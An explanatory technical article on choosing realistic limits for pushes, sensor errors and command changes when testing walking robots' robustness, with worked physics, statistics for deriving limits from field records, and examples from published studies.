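# Setting realistic limits on disturbances and command changes in robot robustness tests

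## What a robustness test does and why it needs limits

In a robustness test, engineers deliberately disturb a robot or abruptly change its commands to find out when it fails. For example, they might shove a walking robot, ending the trial when it either recovers or falls over. Before testing, they have to set limits on how strong the disturbances may be, how long they may last, and how quickly commands may change. The result depends heavily on these limits, because any robot will stay up if the push is soft enough and fall if it is hard enough. Reporting that a robot passed therefore means little unless readers know which disturbances and command changes were tested.

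The question matters most for machines that can fall. A walking robot may collapse if it loses power, whereas a cart rolls to a stop. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a safety standard for industrial robots that can fall in this way, which it calls robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning that they need active control to stay balanced. The humanoid study group of IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, adds that too large an unexpected disturbance can also make such a robot fall at any time during operation and harm itself, its surroundings or people nearby.

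### How a walking robot keeps its balance

*Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuous cycle of sensing and acting. Encoders measure each joint's angle, and an inertial measurement unit measures how the body rotates and accelerates. Many robots also carry cameras or a laser scanner to map the ground ahead. A program called the controller turns these readings into joint movements, typically 50 to 200 times a second. Faster loops inside the motors carry out these movements, and slower, higher-level programs plan the route.

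The four-legged robot ANYmal is a good example because several research groups have published controllers for it. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) describes one that runs 50 times a second, or once every 0.02 s. Each time, the controller receives the speed and rotation of the body, the direction of gravity, the joint angles and speeds, its own previous output, and 108 measurements of terrain height. It returns a target position for every joint, and a simple loop at each motor produces the torque to get there. The controller learned the rules that connect input to output by trial and error in simulation, and engineers call this kind of controller a policy. Other controllers calculate each movement from a physical model of the robot. A robustness test can treat both kinds alike, since the tester only has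 to watch what the robot does.

The controller also receives commands that set how the robot should move. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), a command consists of a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate, and a person can send it with a joystick. On a robot that finds its own way, a navigation program sends the same three numbers. The controller tries to follow any command it receives, even full speed forward and then, one decision later, full speed back.

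*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) lists outside forces among the things the robot cannot observe directly. The controller has no input for a push from the left, for example, so it has to infer the push from its effects, such as a tilting body or a leg that is not where it should be, and by then the robot is already moving.

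The worked examples use an invented robot. It has four legs, a mass of 50 kg and a hip height of 0.5 m, and its controller updates its output every 0.02 s. It walks on ground with a friction coefficient of 0.7, so its feet can push sideways with at most 0.7 times the weight they carry, or about 340 N for the whole robot on level ground. These figures are plausible for a real robot. The ANYmal D in *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), for example, weighs around 55 kg.

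### What counts as a failure

A robot usually fails a robustness test by falling. The standards body ASTM (2023) described stability as "walking without falling-over" when it announced work on a test method for legged robots. A simulator needs a more precise rule for failure. Rudin and colleagues treated any contact on the robot's main body as a crash. Miki and colleagues ended a training run when the body touched the ground or tilted too far, or when a motor exceeded its torque limit.

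The rule for counting successes can change a test's result. Miki and colleagues tested their robot on wooden steps of increasing height, with ten attempts at each height, and counted an attempt as a success if the robot got over the step within 5 seconds. On steps up to 30.5 cm, the robot most often failed by dodging the step sideways without falling. A tester who counted only falls as failures would not have counted those attempts as failures.

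Falls are rare in ordinary use, so testers provoke them. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* reports that an earlier controller for Spot, the company's four-legged robot, averaged hundreds of hours between falls. Miki and colleagues took ANYmal on a 2.2 km hike in the Alps, which it finished in 78 minutes without a fall, but a robot that falls once in several hundred hours would nearly always do the same.

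### What a tester can vary, and how

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, name outside forces, hazardous commands and sensor errors as the three main sources of failure. A force on the body can represent a push or an extra load, and a force on a foot can represent a stumble or a slip. A sensor error might be an estimate of the body's tilt that is off by a degree or two. Many tests use only one of these sources. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) tested a two-legged robot with both constant forces from different directions and random changes to the speed command while it tried to walk forward at 0.5 m/s.

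The tester must also decide who or what picks the disturbance values. For a long time people disturbed robots by hand, with shoves, kicks and sticks, which made it hard to repeat a test or measure how hard the push was. A script avoids both problems by setting the force and timing of each push in advance. *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) pushed a simulated humanoid sideways with 18 N for 0.10 s at 12.00, 12.75 and 13.55 seconds into the walk, with one brief twist in between. Any two controllers tested with that script face the same disturbances, but only the ones somebody thought to include.

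Random pushes cover more, because the computer draws the size, direction and timing of each push from a range the tester sets. But some falls need several unlucky events in the right order, which random draws seldom produce. A learned adversary is a second program that searches for such sequences. It observes the robot, chooses the next push, command or sensor error, and learns by trial and error which choices end in a fall. In simulation, Shi and colleagues' adversary reliably caused falls with a controller that had survived 1,000 trials of simpler pushes.

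Limits matter even more with such an adversary. A person who types "10,000 N" into a script may notice that the number is absurd, but a program rewarded only for making the robot fall will use whatever the limits allow, however unrealistic.

### Training with disturbances and testing with them

Robots are also pushed during training, and these pushes can be mistaken for evidence of robustness. When engineers train a policy in simulation, they vary the physics at random, a technique called domain randomization. Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated robot a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to its sensor readings, and pushed it every 10 seconds, changing its velocity by up to 1 m/s in each horizontal direction. Practice has changed little since. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), the pushes come every 10 to 15 seconds and also reach 1 m/s, while the speed command changes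 every 0.3 to 10 seconds.

All this is meant to produce a policy that still works on a real robot, whose physics never quite match the simulator's. But Frey and colleagues note that the policy learns an average solution, which is not the best one for any particular robot or place. So engineers choose training ranges for their effect on learning. Rudin and colleagues based their sensor noise on measurements from the real robot, but they say they added pushes to teach a more stable stance. A 1 m/s push in training is therefore not an estimate of how hard people push robots in a factory, and it does not show that the finished policy will withstand such a push every time.

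To test robustness, someone has to stop training, keep the policy fixed and count how often the robot succeeds. Rudin and colleagues did this for terrain by commanding trained robots forward at 0.75 m/s and recording how many crossed without their bodies touching the ground. Nearly all managed stairs with steps up to 0.2 m, the highest in training. The robots could not climb slopes steeper than 25 degrees, which was also the steepest slope in training.

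Boston Dynamics has a fleet of Spot robots that together walk for more than 2,000 hours a week. When one falls and engineers can reproduce the fall in simulation, they add the case to either the training set or the evaluation set. The separation matters because success on a training case may show only that the policy has learned that case.

### The problem as Shi, Zhang and colleagues put it

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi and colleagues argue that a tester must first work out what a robot is likely to face in real use, and then set a magnitude limit, the largest value a force or command may take, and a rate limit, the most it may change per unit of time. They write that applying a force of 10,000 N to a 50-kg robot, or changing commands at 100 m/s², "would not provide useful insights into a policy's robustness under typical operational conditions". The limits must come from practical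 experience in field robotics.

A robustness test result is informative only if a better controller and a worse one could score differently, and if the score is relevant to real use. A 10,000 N push meets neither condition, because both controllers would fail and the robot would not face such a force in real use.

Few testers would go that far, but milder disagreements are common, and published numbers do not settle them. Testers usually compare pushes by impulse, the force multiplied by the time it acts, in newton-seconds (N·s). Dividing the impulse by the robot's mass gives the change in speed if nothing resists the push. The scripted push of 18 N for 0.10 s has an impulse of 1.8 N·s and would change the illustrative robot's speed by less than 0.04 m/s. The 1 m/s knock from training corresponds to 50 N·s on the same robot, nearly 28 times as much. Both numbers come from competent research,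 but an engineer cannot use either to determine what pushes a robot will meet in a warehouse.

Standards have not yet filled the gap. ASTM opened its work item *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023), citing the lack of any standard in the area. Two years later, IEEE found no standards with the tools to quantify the risk from actively balancing robots, and concluded that each manufacturer bears the whole burden of proof. Research on measuring the robustness of legged robots is also limited compared with work on improving it, according to *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025). Shi and colleagues say they adjusted their limits carefully to stay realistic, but they do not give a procedure that another engineer could use to turn field experience into a limit in newtons.

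### Three questions, three sets of limits

Part of the difficulty is that testers ask about robustness for different reasons. They may want to know whether the robot will cope in its intended workplace, which of two controllers is better, or under what conditions a controller fails.

Whether the robot will cope depends on its operating conditions, meaning the places, speeds, loads and people its makers intend it for, so the limits for this question have to come from the field. They should cover both intended use and misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, as ISO's draft does. An annoyed worker's kick may well count as such misuse. The answer is close to a yes or no. IEEE similarly describes safety as a minimum requirement that a robot passes or fails, and treats performance separately as a matter of degree.

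Comparing controllers instead requires a range of test conditions in which their performance differs. In *ADP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared humanoid controllers by the impulse that the robot survives in 80% of trials, and their method raised that impulse by 16.7% over the best competing method. The comparison is sound if the controllers face the same pushes, even if no one will ever push the robot that hard. One set of trials can sometimes serve both purposes. The US standards institute, NIST, proposes in its *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark* a set of tasks that any commercial humanoid should manage, and plans to use the same tasks to compare manufacturers' robots.

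A tester can find a controller's breaking point by raising the difficulty until the controller fails. *Learning Natural and Robust Hexapod Locomotion over Complex Terrains via Motion Priors* (2025) reports the largest sudden change of speed that each controller of a six-legged robot could take without a fall. Boston Dynamics lowers the friction in simulation to find the slipperiest floor that Spot can reliably cross. Nothing in this kind of search keeps the difficulty within the range the robot will meet in the field, and the result doesn't show how much the breaking point matters. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any disturbance that causes a failure, finding the most likely such disturbance, and estimating how probable failure is. Only the first can be done without a model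 of how likely each disturbance is.

In an invented example, no shove recorded at a site exceeds 30 N·s, which would change the illustrative robot's speed by 0.6 m/s. Controllers A and B both keep the robot upright after every push up to that level, so on this evidence either will cope there. At 45 N·s, the robot stays up after nine pushes in ten with A and five in ten with B, which gives a buyer some reason to prefer A. At 70 N·s it falls every time with either controller, which shows the engineer designing the next version where to start. Testing only at 70 N·s would have shown that both controllers fail, which would not have helped the site's owner or the buyer.

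## Why disturbances that are too large tell little

The two extreme tests that Shi and colleagues reject, the 10,000 N force and the command changing at 100 m/s², are far beyond what any controller could counter or follow. A walking robot can only speed up or slow down by pushing against the ground, and friction limits how hard it can push.

### The two examples in numbers

A force of 10,000 N is about 20 times the weight of the illustrative 50 kg robot. It accelerates the robot at 200 m/s², so the robot reaches 4 m/s, a running pace for a person, within a single control step of 0.02 s. The controller has had at most one chance to react. Friction at the feet, about 343 N, reduces that speed by only 0.14 m/s in that time. Even if the push then stops and the robot brakes as hard as friction allows, it needs almost 0.6 s and 1.2 m to stop. A push lasting 0.1 s would leave it moving at more than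 19 m/s.

The second example works differently because a command exerts no force. At 100 m/s², the requested speed changes by 2 m/s at every control step, while friction limits the change in the robot's real speed to about 0.14 m/s. If the command flips from 1 m/s forward to 1 m/s backward in one step, even a perfect controller would need 0.29 s, or about 15 steps, to catch up, and by then the command may have flipped many more times. A tester who measures how closely the robot follows such a command is mostly measuring the grip of its feet. The robot may not even fall, since some controllers barely react to commands that change this fast.

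### Where the robot would have to step

A shoved robot can step to catch itself, so friction alone does not decide whether it falls. In *Capture Point*, Pratt, Carff and colleagues set out to calculate when and where the robot must step. A capture point is a place on the ground where the robot can step to come to a complete stop.

The usual calculation replaces the robot with a linear inverted pendulum, a point mass that moves at a constant height h on a weightless leg. If the foot is a distance d ahead of the mass, the ground slows the mass at g × d/h, where g is 9.81 m/s². This braking fades as the mass approaches the foot. The mass passes over a foot that is too close and keeps falling forward, but it stops short of a foot that is too far ahead and falls back. At one distance in between, it comes to rest above the foot. Over that distance, the braking removes ½(g/h)d² of energy per kilogram.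 This must equal the mass's initial kinetic energy per kilogram, ½v², where v is its initial speed, so d = v/√(g/h).

For the illustrative robot, with its centre of mass at hip height, √(g/h) is about 4.43 per second. A push that leaves it moving at 0.4 m/s puts the capture point 0.09 m ahead of its centre of mass. This point is between the feet of most four-legged robots, so a standing robot would not have to step. The 10,000 N push leaves the robot moving at 4 m/s, which puts the capture point 0.90 m ahead.

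The robot cannot make that step. If its front hips sit 0.3 m ahead of the centre of mass (another invented figure), a front foot would have to land 0.6 m beyond the hip, on a leg almost 0.8 m long. Longer legs would not help, because friction limits the braking, g × d/h, to 0.7 × g. A foot that lands more than 0.35 m ahead of the mass will therefore slip. In this model, one step can stop the robot from a speed of at most 0.35 × 4.43, or about 1.55 m/s, whatever the controller does.

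The same reasoning gives the largest impulse that a robot can absorb without stepping. *Emergence of Human-comparable Balancing Behaviors by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives this limit as the robot's mass times √(g/h) times the distance from its centre of mass to the edge of its feet. For Valkyrie, a 137-kg humanoid, *Learning Whole-body Motor Skills for Humanoids* (2020) calculates a limit of about 53 N·s for pushes from the front or back and 78 N·s from the side. A force of 10,000 N reaches the 53 N·s limit in about 5 milliseconds.

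The pendulum is a crude model of a robot, with no trunk to rotate, no legs to swing and a height that never changes. *Capturability-based Analysis of Legged Robot with Consideration of Swing Legs* (2016) proves that a robot with a point foot can stop in one step only by stepping on the capture point, but the proof assumes that the robot can step anywhere at any moment. A real leg might need 0.2 s to swing forward. In that time the gap between the standing foot and the capture point grows to about 2.4 times its original size, so recovery is harder for a real robot than the simple formula suggests.

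Other simplifications make the formula too pessimistic. A robot may take several steps to recover, and Koolen (2011), in *Capturability-Based Analysis and Control of Legged Locomotion*, generalised the idea to stopping without a fall in N steps or fewer. A robot that can gallop at 4 m/s might stay up by slowing over a few strides, provided the push does end after 0.02 s. *Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance* (2022) also notes that tools made for two-legged robots do not transfer directly to four-legged ones, partly because a four-legged robot swings several legs at once. The 0.90 m figure is therefore rough, though it is more than twice what friction allows.

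### When every controller fails

A test with disturbances this large cannot rank controllers. The table gives invented success rates for controllers A, B and C. Controller C only holds the robot's legs stiff.

| Impulse of the push | Change in speed if nothing resists | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 N·s | 0.2 m/s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 N·s | 0.6 m/s | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| 45 N·s | 0.9 m/s | 90% | 50% | 0% |
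| 60 N·s | 1.2 m/s | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| 70 N·s | 1.4 m/s | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 N·s (10,000 N for 0.02 s) | 4.0 m/s | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 200 N·s the best controller scores zero, the same as one that makes no attempt to balance, and more trials would only produce more zeros. At 10 N·s all three controllers pass, even C, so only the rows in between separate them. If an engineer improved B until it matched A, the results at 10 and 200 N·s would not change.

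*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) is a benchmark that tests 17 policies for robot arms on simulated tabletop tasks, with 42 kinds of change to the scene, the sensors, the robot or the instructions. One of these changes alters the timing of the robot's control, for example by adding a fixed delay. Under that change, 15 of the 17 policies succeed in at most 5% of attempts, so the test is almost useless for comparing those 15. The other two succeed in 72% and 87% of attempts, so the tasks can still be done.

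When every policy scores zero, the scores alone can't show whether the task is possible. In one of the benchmark's combined tests, the target object changes colour, the camera shifts, and a further disturbance during the task forces the robot to recover. All five policies tested on this combination scored 0%. Without the colour change, one of the five scored 0.4%. That policy succeeds in 99% of attempts when only the colour changes, so the triple combination is probably possible but extremely hard.

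### When no controller could succeed

It can sometimes be proved mathematically that a task is impossible. In *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025) derive formulas for disturbance sizes that defeat every controller. Their results cover linear systems, in which the next state is a fixed linear function of the current state, plus the effect of the control, plus a disturbance. The control and the disturbance each have a maximum size, and the state has to stay within set limits. The controller knows the current state but has to act before it knows the next disturbance.

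One of their examples amounts to an object sliding along a line without friction. Its position and speed must both stay between −5 and 5, and the control can change its speed by at most 1 per step. Suppose a disturbance can also change the speed, by up to 1.5 per step. The object starts at rest, and since the first push could come from either direction, the best first action is to do nothing. The speed becomes 1.5. From then on the disturbance always pushes in the direction of motion, and the control at full strength cancels only 1 of the 1.5, so the speed grows by 0.5 per step. After nine steps in total it reaches 5.5, which is outside the limit. No other controller would have done better. For this example, the general formula shows that a disturbance more than 1 + 4/k times as strong as the control can force the object outside the limits within k steps, whatever controller is used. Even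 a disturbance only 5% stronger than the control can therefore do this, within 81 steps.

Smaller disturbances can defeat an unstable system, in which an uncorrected deviation grows by some factor every step. The disturbance only has to exceed the control's largest effect divided by that factor, because each push grows for one step before the controller can respond. An inverted pendulum is unstable in this sense. With the illustrative robot's height and control step, the factor is about 1.09, so a disturbance of roughly 92% of the control's largest effect is enough. Letting the robot lean further before the test counts a failure delays the failure but does not prevent it.

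These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a disturbance below the threshold may still be too much for any controller. Trodden and colleagues leave for future work how small a disturbance must be to guarantee that some controller can cope. The theorems also concern the worst sequence of disturbances within the size limit. Random pushes of the same size partly cancel each other, so a controller may survive them for a long time. This distinction matters most with a learned adversary, which is trained to find the worst sequence. If it makes a robot fall using disturbances above the threshold, the fall is not evidence of a weakness in that particular controller.

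*LIBERO-Pro2.0* requires every altered task to leave the robot with positions it can reach without collision and a feasible way to finish. For example, an obstacle may block the arm's route only if another clear route remains. To enforce this, the team reviewed all 1,648 altered tasks six times, each time watching a policy attempt every task twice. They corrected the invalid tasks and removed any combination that still failed the check.

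Testers of walking robots could adopt the same rule. For a push, they can start with the friction and capture-point estimates, which quickly rule out extreme cases such as 10,000 N. These estimates are too rough for pushes near the limit of what the robot can survive. There, the most convincing evidence that recovery is possible is a controller that achieves it. This controller does not have to be practical or one of those under test. It can be a slow program that knows the push in advance, because the aim is only to show that a recovery exists.

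### Failures that belong to the simulator

Very large disturbances can also make the simulation less accurate. Most simulators treat a robot's legs as unbreakable and calculate contact with the ground in short time steps. A foot moving at 4 m/s travels 2 cm in a step of 0.005 s, so it may already be inside an obstacle when the program detects the contact. The force that pushes it out may then be very unlike that of a real impact. A simulated robot might fall because of this error, or stay on its feet after a blow that would have broken a real leg.

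Comparison with a real robot would expose these errors, but few teams want to hit an expensive machine that hard. Shi and colleagues could not accurately reproduce their simulated forces on the real ANYmal, so they checked only the commands and sensor errors on it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* avoids simulating impacts. When a test requires the robot to lose its grip or be knocked out of position, the benchmark sets the outcome directly or takes over the controls within fixed limits.

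Engineers who take such a failure seriously may try to repair it, usually by training the policy further with the disturbances that caused the fall. At 10,000 N this is futile, because a policy that falls every time gets little indication of which actions were better. Somewhat smaller disturbances can do more harm, because the policy may learn to survive them in ways that make its ordinary walking worse. Shi and colleagues warn that too many adversarial cases in training can make a controller over-conservative. They used the adversary in only 5% of cases, with limits they considered realistic, and the average error in following commands rose by no more than 0.008 m/s on any of four terrains. By contrast, a policy trained against pushes it will never meet might keep a low, wide stance and take short steps on every trip through the warehouse.

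### When an excessive test is worth running

There are good reasons to exceed realistic limits on purpose. Engineers load a crane hook until it breaks because a pass at the rated load does not show how much more it can hold. Similarly, a buyer would want to know whether a robot that survives every realistic push has a large margin or almost none.

Shi and colleagues measured this kind of margin. They trained an adversary to work with different maximum forces, let it attack a policy, and lowered the maximum until the policy could withstand it. A policy trained without random pushes failed under the weakest forces. One trained with random pushes withstood more, and further training against an adversary raised its margin again. They also scaled down the errors in the robot's estimate of its own tilt. Errors of up to 3° made the robot fall, but errors of up to 2° did not, either in simulation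 or on the real robot. Real errors reached almost 3° even on a flat indoor floor, so the margin was too small.

A test to destruction works only if it finds the level at which failure begins. For controller A, the tests at 45 N·s and 70 N·s place that level within a fairly narrow range. A single fall at 200 N·s shows only that the limit is lower than that, which was already expected. Testing at several levels is also more reliable than testing at one, because a robot sometimes survives a larger push but falls after a smaller one.

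Rare events also matter, because something that happens once in 10,000 hours of walking would happen about every five weeks in a fleet as busy as Boston Dynamics' Spot robots. Even a force of 10,000 N is possible. A heavy forklift would exert that force on average if it hit the illustrative 50 kg robot at 4 m/s and brought it up to the same speed in 0.02 s. A site with forklifts should plan for such a collision, but not with a balance test, because the robot will fall whatever its controller does. A crash test would show whether the battery stays intact, whether the motors switch off, and where the robot ends up. Those results can differ between designs, and they matter to anyone standing nearby.

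The most serious objection is that narrow limits can hide weaknesses. Most of the policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* succeed in more than 90% of attempts at the standard tasks, but success falls by an average of 26.5 percentage points when something changes while the robot is working. The policy FastWAM succeeds more often than π0.5 under standard conditions (97.8% versus 93.3%), but less often when conditions change during the task (70.1% versus 73.8%). Testing only under standard conditions would therefore have led to choosing the wrong policy for a workplace where conditions change.

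But the benchmark exposed these weaknesses with tasks that its reviewers had judged feasible, by varying the conditions, especially in combination. Five policies each had success rates of 70% to 99% when only the fit between an object and its container changed, or only the object's colour. When both changed at once, none succeeded more than 13% of the time. A tester who worries about missing weaknesses because of the limits should therefore try more kinds of disturbance, and more combinations, before increasing the force.

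Raising the magnitude limit makes sense when the limit is based on little evidence. If the largest shove recorded at a site is 30 N·s but the record covers only two quiet weeks, a harder shove may well come later. Testing at 45 N·s is then a reasonable precaution, and A and B differ at that level. Testing at 200 N·s would need evidence that something on the site can hit the robot that hard.

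## Turning field records into a limit

A limit of 30 N·s or 45 N·s for the warehouse means little unless someone can explain where the number came from. An engineer can derive such a limit in six steps:

1. Describe the robot's operating conditions.
2. List the events that could disturb the robot there or suddenly change its command.
3. Find or make a record of how large each kind of event is and how often it happens.
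4. Choose a statistic that turns the record into one number, such as the largest value observed.
5. Add a margin and state what it is for.
6. Write down the source of the number, so that someone else can check or replace it.

In an invented example, a robot will carry small parts around a warehouse with a flat concrete floor, at up to 1 m/s, while people work there. People may squeeze past it in the aisles, a trolley may roll into it, and one of its feet may catch on a pallet or slip on plastic wrap. The navigation program may also command a sudden stop when somebody steps out. Each kind of event needs its own record and limit. The conditions come first because a record made on another kind of floor, or at another speed, may not apply.

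The list should include things people do to a robot without meaning harm. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) mentions leaning on the robot, grabbing it for support and pushing it incidentally. A robot's own load can also disturb it. The humanoid in *RPL* (2026) completed 6 of 10 runs over a course that included stepping stones and a staircase. One run failed because the load on its hook swung and upset its balance more than the forces used in training had.

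### What published records contain

Published accounts of real falls help most with the list of events. At the 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition held by the US military's research agency, robots drove a car, opened a door, used a drill and climbed stairs with help from remote operators. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects the teams' own explanations of what went wrong. Operators on all of the top six teams made major errors, which led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Robots that fell had often pushed or pulled themselves over, and Atkeson and colleagues concluded that researchers had concentrated too much on recovery from outside pushes. The teams reported voluntarily, so their accounts are better evidence of what causes failures than of how often they happen.

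*Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) reports 33 timed runs, in which the robot succeeded 19 times, fell 10 times, and four times reached a position from which it could not continue walking. Incorrect force-sensor readings caused six of the 14 failures and toes stubbed on cinder blocks caused four, and none of the listed causes was a push.

DARPA's later Subterranean Challenge sent robots to search tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves. According to *CERBERUS* (2022), one team's problems in the early rounds included poor terrain maps, wheels slipping in mud and robots getting stuck on obstacles.

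*ForEnt* (Kirdwichai and Tarapore, 2026), one of the most detailed records, reports 69 entrapments in 1.7 km, or about one every 25 m, for a small four-legged robot steered by remote control through eight forest sites. The robot tripped 33 times, caught its legs in vegetation 21 times, came to rest on top of a log or branch 10 times and sank into soft soil 5 times. To find these events, a program flagged every period of more than 3 seconds in which the robot was over 0.3 m/s slower than its command, and a person then checked the video. The operator also followed a fixed rule, holding the forward command for about 3 seconds after the robot got stuck, so another team could repeat the count.

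All these records count and classify failures, but they seldom measure the forces involved. An engineer can use them to decide to test for stumbles, but not to decide whether to simulate one with 15 N or 150 N. The engineer needs experiments that measured the forces directly to make that choice.

Manufacturers have much larger records. Boston Dynamics reports that its Spot robots have walked more than 250,000 km. According to the company's *Spot Privacy Notice*, robots can send back data on distance walked, falls and collisions, which the owner can also read. But only the company can read the service logs, which hold the raw sensor data, and it deletes them six months after upload if it no longer needs them.

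An owner who wants to know how hard people push a robot should therefore start a separate record on the first day. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) similarly recommends logging errors from the start, including how long the robot takes to recover, because long deployments reveal problems that short trials rarely do.

Each entry in a record of pushes should give the force, its duration and direction, and what the robot was doing. Direction can greatly affect whether the robot falls. In *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling* (2022), a robot did not fall in 100 trials of a 40 N push along its direction of travel combined with 25 N from the left. When the 25 N came from the right, it fell in 5 of 10 trials.

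### From a record to a number

The simplest statistic is the largest value observed. Its reliability depends on the number of recorded events, n. Suppose the n recorded shoves and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that the same values are equally likely to occur in any order. Each of the n + 1 shoves is then equally likely to be the hardest, so the next shove exceeds all the recorded ones with probability 1/(n + 1), ignoring ties. With 99 recorded shoves, that probability is 1%, whatever the distribution of shoves.

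That 1% applies to a single shove. By the same reasoning, the probability that at least one of the next m shoves exceeds the old maximum is m/(n + m). If the warehouse recorded 99 shoves in four weeks and shoves continue at the same rate, the chance of a new maximum is 50% over the next four weeks and 91% over the next 40. The formula doesn't show how much harder the new shove will be.

An engineer must also count events rather than sensor readings, so for a limit on stumbles, n is the number of stumbles. When a robot logs its tilt 50 times a second, neighbouring readings are nearly identical, and one stumble may account for dozens of them. The formula does not apply if the warehouse gets busier, because the old and new shoves are then no longer exchangeable.

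A high percentile is less sensitive to a single freak event or faulty reading than the recorded maximum is. An engineer who sets the limit at the 99th percentile accepts that one shove in a hundred will be harder than any in the test. This may be acceptable if a fall only delays a delivery, but not if the robot could fall on someone. Estimating a percentile this high also takes a lot of data. With 99 independent recorded shoves, there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 99) that even the hardest is below the true 99th percentile. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 299 shoves.

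An extreme-value estimate goes beyond the recorded values. The engineer fits a curve to only the hardest shoves and uses it to calculate the level that shoves will exceed once, on average, in a chosen period. Suppose 10 of the 99 shoves were harder than 20 N·s, by an average of 3.5 N·s. The simplest curve is exponential, meaning that shoves become rarer by the same factor with every extra newton-second. The level is then 20 + 3.5 × ln N, where N is the number of shoves above 20 N·s expected in the period. At 10 such shoves every four weeks, N is 130 for one year and the level is about 37 N·s. For ten years, N is 1,300 and the level is about 45 N·s. "Once a year" is an average, and the chance of at least one shove above the one-year level in any given year is about 63%.

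These results depend heavily on the choice of curve. If very hard shoves are somewhat more common than the exponential curve implies, the ten-year level could be much higher. For example, a generalised Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 0.2 and the same average excess gives a one-year level of 43 N·s and a ten-year level of 65 N·s. In the invented results for controller A, the robot stays up after 90% of pushes at 45 N·s but only 40% at 60 N·s, so the choice of curve could decide whether A passes. Ten shoves are far too few to show which curve is right. *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling* describes a similar problem for legged robots in general, where the amount of data needed to estimate risk is hard to collect in either simulation or the field.

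For a short record, the largest observed value plus a margin is therefore easier to defend. If the hardest of the 99 shoves was 30 N·s, a margin of 50% gives 45 N·s. The written entry might read: "The limit is 45 N·s, sideways, on the body. The hardest of 99 shoves recorded in the aisles over four weeks in March was 30 N·s. We multiplied it by 1.5 because the record is short and does not cover the Christmas rush." A reader who disagrees with the 1.5 can change it and recalculate the limit.

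Stating the margin also prevents people from adding it more than once. If the person who measures the shoves, the test engineer and the safety officer each add 50% without telling the others, the limit rises from 30 to 101 N·s. That would change the robot's speed by 2 m/s, which is more than any controller can stop in one step, according to the pendulum estimate.

### A limit with a measurement behind it

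The best-documented example is the limit on orientation error in the tests by Shi and colleagues. While an ANYmal walked across a flat indoor floor, they compared its own estimate of its orientation with motion capture, in which cameras around the room track the robot. The peak error, as mentioned earlier, was almost 3°. They then let their adversary add errors of up to 3°, which left almost no margin above the largest observed value. These errors made the robot fall when combined with changes to its speed and turning commands.

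The same paper gives no such measurements for its other limits:

| Quantity | Limit | Published basis |
|---|---|---|
| Error in estimated orientation | ±3° | Motion capture on a flat indoor floor |
| Same error, in tests of the retrained policy | ±5° | Expert knowledge |
| Forward and sideways speed commands | ±0.5 m/s | No measurement given |
| Turning-rate command | ±0.5 rad/s | No measurement given |
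| Force on a foot | ±15 N | No measurement given |

The limits set without measurements may be sensible, and ±0.5 m/s is a modest walking speed, but a reader can't check whether 15 N is typical of a real stumble or far too low. The rate limits allow each value to change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02 s control step, which is 0.3° for orientation error. The motion-capture data offer some support for this, because the real error did not often switch between positive and negative, but Shi and colleagues do not derive the one-tenth figure from them.

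Even the 3° limit is supported by measurement only for flat indoor floors. Shi and colleagues note that the errors tend to grow significantly on uneven or slippery ground outdoors, or when something disturbs the robot, so 3° is probably too low for a robot that works outdoors.

### Limits taken from plant data

Engineers outside robotics face the same problem. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested programs meant to detect tampering with an industrial process. The tests needed limits on how far and how fast each temperature, pressure, flow or other signal could change. For a simulated chemical process with 53 signals, the process description supplied limits for only two, the reactor's pressure and temperature. For the other 51, Blakely used the range observed in the data plus a margin. Blakely set each rate limit at twice the fastest change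 observed in that signal. These rate limits differed by a factor of more than 5,000, partly because the signals use different units, so no single number would have worked for all of them.

Blakely calls the doubling an "auditable heuristic" and says it does not come from physics. The limits reflect only what the process had been observed to do, so a disturbance that exceeds them may still be possible. The study also used data from a real plant, a liquid-sodium test loop. It had no declared limits for individual signals, so every limit came from the plant's own data. When Blakely divided the plant's record into segments, 96.4% of them showed steady operation, and none showed a start-up, a shutdown or a period of trouble.

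Limits based on such a record may be too tight for a start-up, when temperatures and flows could change much faster. Doubling the fastest recorded change helps only if changes during start-up are less than twice that fast, which the record can't show. A walking robot's record can have the same gap if it covers only routine patrols and not the robot standing up on a slope or two people lifting it into a van.

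### How records mislead

The hardest events often have incomplete records, because the robot falls and the log stops. If the measured force had reached 200 N when the log ended, the entry should be "at least 200 N". Deleting it as incomplete would lower the limit. Kirdwichai and Tarapore kept runs that ended early when a motor shut down or a sensor mount broke. At one site, such a failure forced a restart after only 12 m, but the first run contained two entrapments.

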